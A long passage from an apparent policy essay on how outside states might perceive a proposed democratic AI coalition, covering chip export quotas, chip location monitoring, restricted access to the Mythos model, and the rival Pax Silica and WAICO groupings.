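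Only 18 countries and territories were in the top tier. The middle tier had well over a hundred members, including India, Brazil, Switzerland, Israel and Poland. Each could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about three years, or more if its government signed an agreement with Washington. The middle tier included 17 of the EU's 27 members, and the European Commission publicly objected that the rule treated EU countries differently. Polish ministers asked why their country, a close NATO ally, was in the middle tier.

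In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have burdened industry and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department had a political reason to criticise the previous administration's work, but the European complaints show that the rule did damage relations.

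For most middle-tier countries, the quota was more insulting than harmful. Few of them planned to buy close to 50,000 advanced chips, and small orders did not count towards the quota. The countries that stood to lose were those with ambitious plans for data centres, such as India and the Gulf states, and an AI coalition would most want these countries as partners.

Gupta and Reddie argue that in the Global South, compute limits amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment". Local developers who cannot build their own systems have to rent them from companies in the North. Chip limits also do not affect the surveillance tools that people in the South already face, because those tools run on ordinary hardware. The criticism applies more to a permanent system of quotas than to a ban aimed at one rival's military.

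Later events made the security reasons harder to believe. In December 2025, the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Less than a year earlier, the United States had planned to ration chips for Poland. The simplest explanation is that two administrations disagreed, which gives an outside state little reassurance because it has to plan for whichever administration comes next.

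### Monitoring of computing power

The coalition could monitor computing power through location verification. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one thousandth of a second must come from a chip less than 150 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the chip's location down to a country. The check does not reveal what the chip is computing.

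Chinese regulators treated American proposals to track exported chips as a security concern. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for such tracking and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

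No public evidence shows that the H20 had a backdoor, but American plans to track chips were real. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would have required location verification in advanced chips, and the White House's AI plan that July recommended exploring it. In August Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of servers to catch smugglers. By December Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A Chinese official could easily expect that optional tracking would become compulsory, or that a remote off switch might follow.

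China may also have issued the summons to protect its own chipmakers, since its regulators were already discouraging companies from buying the H20. The two motives are hard to separate. But the United States reasoned in much the same way when it shut the Chinese company Huawei out of its telephone networks. American officials relied mostly on what Beijing could one day order Huawei to do, and published no proof of a backdoor in the equipment.

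Monitoring would look less threatening if a chip's owner could inspect the mechanism and if the same checks applied to American data centres. A tracker hidden in a shipment provides almost none of this reassurance, even if its only purpose is to catch smugglers.

### Restricted access to powerful defensive models

Outside states had their first real experience of this measure in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, only to selected companies and agencies. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The defensive case for this is strong, because everyone who uses a web browser benefits from a repair to it, including people in Beijing and Nairobi.

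Outside states had reasons to see it differently. Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries eventually received access. Other countries had to hope that one of those institutions used the same software they did. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) warned that developing countries would be among the first to suffer if such capabilities spread, because their institutions are less resilient, while the important safety tests took place elsewhere. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If those reports are right, the model used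 to protect the coalition's networks is also used to attack networks outside it.

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that the White House reacted with alarm and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The episode fits the security dilemma well. A government that feared Mythos would want access to find the flaws in its own networks, but one planning attacks would also want access, and Anthropic could not have told the two apart from the request alone.

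In June 2026 the restriction was extended to US allies. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public, and had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of talks. On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality quickly enough, so it shut the models off for everyone.

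The government's reason seems to have been a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* adds another reported motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos 5. The government restored access for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June.

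The ban lasted 18 days, but governments and companies noticed that Washington had been able to impose it. Tejasvi Surya, an Indian member of parliament from the ruling party, complained in Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) that Washington had cut off "every foreign national on earth, overnight, without notice". The founder of the South Korean company Upstage called for as much self-reliance as possible, and Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. A Chinese AI company used the episode to advertise a freely downloadable model that cannot be withdrawn.

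One government imposed the ban against the wishes of the company concerned, and no coalition existed to approve or reject it. Supporters could argue that a coalition with agreed rules would have prevented it. That is plausible for members, but it would not help an outside state, which would have no part in the rules. Even Japan and the EU, obvious candidates for membership, lost access without being consulted.

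A coalition could make restricted access look much less threatening to outside states by using its best models to find flaws in software used worldwide and sending the fixes to every country's cyber response team. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the related point that efforts to keep models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from making networks harder to attack.

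### Conditional benefits

Amodei compares the offer of AI benefits to Atoms for Peace, an American programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Under it, the United States helped dozens of countries get research reactors and training in return for promises to use them peacefully. Amodei's aim is generous, and nearly all aid has some conditions.

The programme's history supports both the coalition's worries and those of outside states. India promised to use a Canadian reactor, supplied with American heavy water, only for peaceful purposes, and then used plutonium from it in the 1974 nuclear test. A supplier would conclude that it needs firmer conditions, while a recipient would remember that the main exporting countries afterwards met in private in London and tightened the terms for everyone. A hospital system that runs on the coalition's AI could have its terms tightened in the same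 way, at much shorter notice.

India now seems worried about this. In June 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior official in its electronics and IT ministry, went to Washington and asked for assurances that access to American models would not be cut off abruptly. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that American officials promised consistent access for trusted partners. India still wants to use these models in health care and farming. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that its government has also started planning AI infrastructure under domestic control.

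Poorer countries have less to bargain with. Ryan (2026) points out in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that Amodei's 2026 essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits. Ryan would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting testing standards. A recipient that had helped write the conditions would have less reason to see them as a tool of control.

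How threatening the offer looks also depends on what happens to states that refuse. Amodei wants to make membership attractive "and the costs of remaining outside it clear". Most governments will see an ordinary bargain if refusing only means missing out on extra benefits, but the offer starts to look like a threat if the coalition also withholds chips or defences against AI attacks.

### AI services that autocracies cannot block

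Amodei wants democracies to offer people in autocracies AI services that their governments cannot block or monitor. He thinks propaganda would probably be unnecessary, because countering malicious attacks and letting information flow freely would be enough. Reading accurate news is not an attack on anyone, and many people living under censorship would welcome the service.

Accurate news may be more dangerous than propaganda to a government that rules through censorship. The services are also supposed to help dissidents organise. Corr (2025), a sympathetic reader, makes the political purpose explicit in the title *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, and expects AI to defeat censorship and the Chinese people then to bring about democratic reform themselves. Beijing would agree with Corr about the plan's purpose, so diplomats would have no misunderstanding to clear up. The security dilemma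 in its pure form concerns states that would be content to leave each other alone, whereas this measure would aim to change how the other state is governed.

Nobody has deployed such a service, but Starlink, the American satellite internet network, comes close. Iranians have used smuggled terminals to get online during government shutdowns. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, that the terminals were operating without a licence, and the agency's radio board sided with Iran. In 2025, after its war with Israel, Iran made using Starlink a crime, which shows that an autocracy can punish people for using a service it cannot block.

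Democracies might object too. India's government has ordered more internet shutdowns than almost any other, usually arguing that rumours spread violence. It would be unlikely to welcome an AI service that stayed online during a shutdown.

### Military superiority

The coalition wants military superiority as a deterrent. It reasons that rivals would not start a war they could not win, so democracies could live without fear of an AI-equipped attack. Amodei's 2026 programme covers mutual defence, including AI-run cyber defences, drones and intelligence sharing.

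An outside state could read other parts of the plan as more threatening. Amodei hopes that democracies can turn their superiority into a "durable advantage", and relies on it to help make rivals give in. A force that only had to defend the coalition's members would not need to be that strong. Jervis notes that governments watch for this difference. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan argued that an American margin of ten percentage points in heavy cruisers mattered because it would make an attack on Japan possible.

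Amodei's comparison of Second World War Marines with medieval swordsmen would worry a rival more than any lead in cruisers. If a three-year lead can create a gap that wide, a country that waits to see how the coalition behaves may lose the ability to respond. China and Russia already talk about security in these terms. Xinhua's *China, Russia see destructive external interference as main source of instability* (2026) reports that their heads of government condemn coercion through force and the division of the world into rival blocs.

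Amodei proposes limits on what democracies may do. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises the rule in his January 2026 essay: democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them resemble their autocratic opponents. But the limits mostly protect the democracies' own citizens. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), note that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. He reasonably argues that democracies may need such weapons against an aggressor such as Russia in Ukraine, but his position gives people in Shanghai no protection.

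American conduct also affects how an outside state would read these measures. A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, wrote that Amodei wanted to strengthen a military whose president had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another. The language is polemical, but a foreign defence ministry would weigh the same events.

### A worked example

In an invented example of how a careful government might combine such evidence, the coalition is either purely defensive or out to dominate. The outside state initially puts the probability that the coalition is defensive at 0.7, then sees it build up its military. A defensive coalition would do this with probability 0.8, because it has real enemies, and a dominating one with probability 0.95.

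The outside state's new belief follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The chance that the coalition is defensive and builds up is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The chance that it is dominating and builds up is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The new probability that it is defensive is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.285), or about 0.66.

The coalition could instead let outsiders inspect its own AI programmes. A defensive coalition might do this half the time, since inspection exposes secrets. A dominating one would do it only 5 per cent of the time, because it has more to hide. The outside state's belief that the coalition is defensive would then rise to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.015), or about 0.96.

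The state must also decide whether to trust the coalition or hedge, for example by buying from both blocs. If it trusts a coalition that turns out to want domination, it loses 100. If it hedges, it loses 10 whatever the coalition wants, but we assume it avoids the loss of 100. The state should therefore hedge when the probability of domination times 100 is more than 10, which is when it believes the probability that the coalition is defensive is below 0.9.

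| What the state sees | Probability if defensive | Probability if dominating | Belief that the coalition is defensive | Expected loss from trusting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | – | 0.70 | 30 | Hedge |
| Military build-up | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 34 | Hedge |
| No build-up | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 9.7 | Trust, narrowly |
| Coalition refuses inspection | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 45 | Hedge |
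| Coalition accepts inspection | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 4 | Trust |
| Build-up, but coalition accepts inspection | 0.40 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 5 | Trust |

The build-up barely changes the state's trust in the coalition, because both kinds of coalition would probably arm. With its trust at 0.7, the state would have hedged anyway. If the decisions to arm and to accept inspection are independent, trust in a coalition that does both still ends up at 0.95, so the coalition would not have to disarm to earn trust. Refusing inspection reduces trust more than the build-up does.

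These results depend heavily on how hard inspection is to fake. If a dominating coalition would accept inspection more than about 13 per cent of the time, perhaps by showing only harmless sites, the outside state's confidence in the coalition falls below 0.9 and it hedges again. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states already accept IAEA inspections in this weak form, at civilian facilities they choose.

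A rival has more at stake than a trading partner. If China put the loss from misplaced trust at 1,000 instead of 100, it would need a belief of 0.99 that the coalition was defensive, and even full inspection would not be enough. Inspections would also have to continue. If the coalition had a 5 per cent chance each year of turning from defence to domination, a belief of 0.96 would fall to 0.91 after one year and 0.87 after two.

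Opening the coalition's laboratories to outsiders might show a hostile state how to attack it. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only in rare conditions, when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. With AI, attack and defence mostly look alike. The coalition would therefore probably have to start with partial measures, such as outside checks on how many chips a data centre holds, which reveal less but also give other states less reassurance.

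### Which measures look most threatening?

Different outside states would rank the coalition's measures differently by threat. The table ranks seven measures, with 1 the most threatening, for China, a rival, and for India, a non-aligned democracy with ambitions in AI.

| Measure | China | India | What the ranking rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military superiority | 1 | 7 | Inference from missile defence; India has its own reasons to want China deterred |
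| AI services that governments cannot block | 2 | 5 | Inference from Chinese doctrine, Iran's reaction to Starlink and India's internet shutdowns |
| Uninvited operations against rogue AI agents | 3 | 4 | Inference; no known case |
| Restricted access to powerful models | 4 | 1 | Evidence for India; for China, one reported request and inference |
| Monitoring through chips | 5 | 6 | Evidence for China; inference for India |
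| Chip denial or quotas | 6 | 2 | Evidence of objections for China; for India, inference from its quota and its plans |
| Conditional benefits | 7 | 3 | India's request for assurances; inference for China |

In the ranking for India, the first place is the best supported, because Indian officials and politicians reacted to an actual cut-off within days. The last place, military superiority, is much less certain. India is close to the United States on China but has for decades refused to join formal alliances, and a permanent American lead might worry it more once China was no longer the main danger.

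China may object more to monitoring than to chip denial, even though Beijing has complained about export controls for years. Chinese regulators were reluctant to let companies buy the H20 even when it was on sale, which suggests that they preferred fewer chips to chips they did not trust. They could also have been trying to help domestic chipmakers, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The top three items on China's list are all inferences, because no coalition has yet taken any of these measures on the scale Amodei describes. They rest on the importance the Party attaches to staying in power and on nearly six decades of argument over missile shields. Operations against rogue agents could move down the list quickly if the coalition asked for permission first, since an operation Beijing had agreed to would be ordinary police cooperation.

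Other outside states would need their own lists. Vietnam hedges between the blocs as India does, but it is a one-party state, so it would probably put AI services it could not block near the top of its list. A poor country with few data centres and no powerful enemies might worry most about conditional benefits, because it would have the least power to renegotiate them.

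## How have states responded to rival AI coalitions so far?

Since December 2025 the United States and China have each launched an international AI group, and most governments have joined neither. By autumn 2026 the two groups had about 60 members between them, out of 193 UN states. Even if the European Commission's signature on the American declaration counts for all 27 EU countries, more than a hundred states belonged to neither. In late October Kazakhstan was still the only state in both.

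### Pax Silica and the June statement

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in December 2025. The declaration is not binding and covers the physical side of AI, from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Trump administration wanted stable supplies of critical minerals and a counterweight to China's control over them.

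Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February. More European countries followed in the spring, along with the Philippines. The EU signed in June to secure supply chains and create new opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The group had 24 members by its second summit, on 25 and 26 June. In IANS's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, called it a "two-way street" whose members could help set its priorities. Italy signed a month after the summit.

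At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a broader text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories support regulation that encourages innovation, joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and joint exports of their AI technology to other countries. The commitments are worded softly, with verbs such as "aim", "plan" and "seek". Nothing in the statement stops a signatory from joining another group.

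Some Pax Silica members are not democracies. Qatar and the UAE are monarchies whose people cannot vote out their rulers, and Kazakhstan has never held an election that international observers judged free and fair. Bahrain, another monarchy, signed the June statement without joining Pax Silica. The statement lists entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as shared values but does not mention democracy or human rights.

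This makes Pax Silica a poor test of Amodei's proposal. Amodei would require every member to reject AI-powered repression at home. The UAE joined Pax Silica without having to meet that condition, so its membership is not evidence either way about whether it would accept one. Pax Silica also has no common safety rules, no joint testing of dangerous models and no plan for dealing with rogue AI agents. Outside states have therefore not yet had to react to most of the measures an AI entente would take. The record does show how governments behave when a great power offers them a place in its AI supply chain and then hints that they must give up the alternative.

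In June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme that came closer to Amodei's idea. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they considered giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models.

One episode in the Gulf is relevant to stabilization measures. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, offered to show continuously where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. The company presented this as a model for other Pax Silica countries, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Chinese regulators had treated much less intrusive tracking as a security threat. The UAE had good reasons to see this kind of measure differently, because it wanted large numbers of chips and had designed the monitoring itself.

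### WAICO and the letter telling states to choose

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so it cannot have begun as a response to the American group. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General attending. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement includes a promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The Next Web, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that there were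 38 signatories by mid-August.

Around the same time, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that American officials had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that countries that joined China's framework would lose their place in the American one. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Reuters report at length. The draft told governments that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment they could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways".

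The draft overstated what the signatories had agreed to. The June statement contains no promise of exclusivity, and some of the 35, including Bahrain, had not signed the Pax Silica declaration.

On 19 August, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that all countries may choose their partners according to their own conditions and needs, and asked for respect for their digital sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). This is standard Chinese doctrine, and China gave up nothing by repeating it. WAICO was a month old and had few rich members, so it could only gain from states that belonged to both groups.

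The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. No public report up to early December shows that they sent it. *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Радио Азаттык, the Central Asian service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe, mentions reports that Kazakhstan had been asked to choose between the two groups. But *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, still listed the country in both on 22 October.

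It is hard to say whether the threat worked. WAICO's growth from 29 to 38 is not evidence of defiance, because almost all of that month had passed before the letter became public. No wave of Pax Silica members joined WAICO afterwards, but the warning may have deterred them or they may never have wanted to join. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is the most useful case because it was still openly weighing the option that the letter would have closed. Its government told parliament in September that China had invited it to join WAICO and that it was considering the invitation, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

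Both groups became more formal in November. China ratified the WAICO agreement. Ratification matters because signing a treaty of this kind usually shows only that a state intends to join. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises to better protect sensitive AI technology that could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage. 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, names India, Qatar and the UAE among the signatories and says Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign the following week.

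The San Francisco Declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still listed ten signatories on 3 December and raised the question of how Washington would pay for a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo-checking project in Panama. Ten is well under half of Pax Silica's membership, and many governments that willingly signed a general declaration have been slower to sign one about keeping technology from adversaries.

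### Why governments joined

A government that joins one of these groups may be aligning itself with a great power, hedging between two of them, or seeking chips, money and training. These motives overlap, but they should lead to different behaviour under pressure. An aligned state would readily give up the other side's offer, a hedging state would accept some loss to keep both, and a state seeking benefits would take the better offer.

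Kazakhstan is the clearest case of hedging. It borders both China and Russia, and oil makes up about half of its exports. *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2026) says the country wants investment, technology transfer and domestic factories to process minerals it would otherwise export raw. Three weeks after signing in Washington, Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai, where President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and said that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

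According to RUSI, Kazakhstan depends heavily on the United States for the most valuable parts of its AI system. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. A planned $10 billion data centre complex in the coal town of Ekibastuz would need 100,000 more AI chips. Developers built the two main Kazakh-language models on models released by the American company Meta. China supplies other parts of the system. If Washington insisted that Kazakhstan choose between the two countries, it would have a lot of leverage, but Kazakhstan would still border China. On 9 November, Kemelova (2026) still described the arrangement as dual in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*.

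Singapore's interest in joining WAICO has more to do with rules than hardware. *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, stressed that AI systems need to work together across borders, because conflicting standards would burden Singaporean companies. One political scientist thought that membership would give the country more say over standards if WAICO turned out to be independent and substantial. Another saw membership as a way to rely less on the United States. Analysts also warned that joining could bring American technology sanctions. The ten older members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, have no common position. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, while Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were founding signatories of WAICO.

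Among the large non-aligned states, India has come closest to aligning with the United States. It was absent from Pax Silica's launch, and opposition politicians criticised the government for being left out. When India joined on 20 February 2026, it also signed a separate AI partnership with the United States. ANI reports that both countries promised a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in that agreement. India has stayed out of WAICO, probably in large part because of its border dispute with China, even though it belongs to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that also includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. But India has not accepted full dependence on the United States. It has sought assurances against an American cut-off and is planning its own AI infrastructure.

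Brazil chaired BRICS in July 2025, when the group's leaders issued a statement calling for global AI governance centred on the UN and on development. WAICO offers Brazil a standing organisation with similar priorities. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly in protest at the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The tariff was an unusually clear case of interference in the ordinary sense, since a court case against a politician is an internal affair. It may have made WAICO more attractive to Brazil, but Brazil's earlier positions already gave it reason to favour the organisation.

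Indonesia's and South Africa's motives have to be inferred from their other choices. Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025 while also applying to join the OECD, so it is hedging across several organisations even though it belongs to only one of the two AI groups. South Africa may not have received an American offer. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and then said it would not invite South Africa to the next one.

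Poorer members speak mostly about development. Pakistan's government wants to narrow the AI gap between countries, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes an Ethiopian ministry on digital transformation and technology cooperation.

| State | Group, by autumn 2026 | Stated reasons or circumstances | Most likely reading |
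|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Both | American chips and investment; Chinese technology; a say in the rules | Hedging |
| Singapore | Pax Silica; considering WAICO in September | Compatible standards; influence over them | Hedging |
| India | Pax Silica | Border dispute with China; access to American technology | Partial alignment |
| UAE | Pax Silica | Large purchases of American chips | Benefits |
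| Brazil | WAICO | UN-centred governance; tariff dispute with Washington | Unclear |
| Indonesia | WAICO | Member of BRICS and candidate for the OECD | Hedging through other bodies |
| South Africa | WAICO | Poor relations with Washington | Few alternatives |
| Pakistan, Ethiopia | WAICO | Development and the AI divide | Benefits |

States made more of these choices to gain benefits than out of loyalty to either side. The benefits are modest so far. Qi and Yin report that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Even if these places went only to WAICO's other 37 signatories, each would get an average of about 27 a year.

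Joining has also required little of governments, so it is weak evidence of how strongly they feel. Pax Silica is not binding, and WAICO has not yet required its members to do anything difficult. Most of the governments that gave reasons for joining talked about investment, skills and standards. Beijing objects to interference in its statements much more often than the states that joined its organisation do, so the 38 signatures don't show that 38 governments support China's doctrine. These states may still care about sovereignty, since a minister announcing a new partnership has little reason to bring up grievances.

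### Is WAICO a new kind of institution?

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO with fourteen other AI governance bodies and agreements in June, a month before its founding. They used public documents to code who may join each one, how much formal structure it has and what it gives priority to. Each document received 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles. The researchers then combined five of these into an index:

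orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a body leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. The structure score gives a body one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or agreement | Who may join | Orientation | Structure (0–5) |
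|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club members | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combined WAICO's three features: membership open to every state, no test of values, and development as the first priority. The Western-led bodies mostly do the opposite, and none of the eight in the sample makes development a central aim.

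The finding about development is fairly robust, but the claim that WAICO is unique is less so. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1 instead of zero. UNESCO also scores +1, half a point below China's 2023 initiative. Half a point is the smallest step in the coding, so one different judgment about one principle could make their scores equal. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores.

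They also had to code WAICO from its plans. Founding speeches tend to promise openness to everyone, before the organisation has to decide who pays and who votes. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, a Chinese state university in Beijing, and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests, have released their data, and openly acknowledge how little of WAICO had been set up. Still, their central finding is convenient for the Chinese government, so researchers elsewhere should repeat the coding.

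The sample also leaves out Pax Silica, the most important new American-led coalition. Including it would have complicated the contrast between Western coalitions that screen members for shared values and a Chinese body that doesn't, because Pax Silica screens for trust and usefulness to the supply chain and has admitted several autocracies.

Guey and colleagues made testable predictions about WAICO. They expected it to attract mainly developing countries, and it has. They expected it to set no political condition for membership, and none has come to light. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies that asks members to support democratic values. That division exists, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups, and Serbia had chaired the partnership.

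Guey and colleagues call WAICO a case of "competitive regime creation", a term the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane introduced in 2014. It describes states that are dissatisfied with an international institution and set up a new one to challenge its rules. When states instead take their case to another existing institution, Morse and Keohane call it "regime shifting". China has done both, since it also promotes digital sovereignty at the UN.

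The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a close precedent for rival AI coalitions. China launched the bank after years of complaints about China's small share of votes in the World Bank and the IMF. In 2015 the United States urged its allies to stay out. Britain joined anyway, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea followed, while Japan stayed away. The allies that joined wanted business and a voice inside the bank, but they also stayed in the World Bank, so joining a rival institution need not mean rejecting the old one. AI is a harder case, because Washington can withhold chips from a country that defies it, and it had no comparable way to pressure the bank's members.

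### American objections to global AI rules

The United States has rejected international control of AI more bluntly than most countries in the Global South. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He repeated this at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That month the General Assembly voted by 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which can only assess evidence. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Paraguay joined Pax Silica four months later.

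Helberg calls this position "innovation sovereignty". Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* reports that the initiative promotes it in opposition to the "digital sovereignty" of forums such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, which Helberg thinks could lead to "synchronized mediocrity". Chinese officials use "sovereignty" to defend a government's control over information and its choice of suppliers, while American officials use it mainly to defend companies from rules that might slow them down. But both governments are refusing to let outsiders decide how AI develops on their territory.

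Washington's position is also inconsistent, because it claims more freedom for itself than it offers its partners. The administration will not let a UN panel advise it on AI, yet it drafted a letter telling 35 other governments which AI organisations they could join. Supporters can fairly answer that the United States may choose its own partners and that a country excluded from Pax Silica would lose only a privilege. The law on withholding benefits largely supports them, but a government such as Singapore's or Kazakhstan's would still notice the inconsistency.

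The American position also complicates the entente strategy. Amodei's coalition would need common safety rules, but the United States, which would be its most powerful member, currently resists letting anyone else write rules for its AI industry. Other democracies would have to decide whether joining the coalition would simply mean accepting American policy.

Sovereignty disputes have already arisen inside Pax Silica. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency that manages former military bases said that the United States had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff. He said his government had refused. Helberg denied having sought immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. The dispute arose even though the Philippines is one of America's closest allies in Asia and its government wanted the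 project.

### The Trump–Xi talks

The United States and China were also talking to each other while they recruited partners. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

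The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader but much vaguer.

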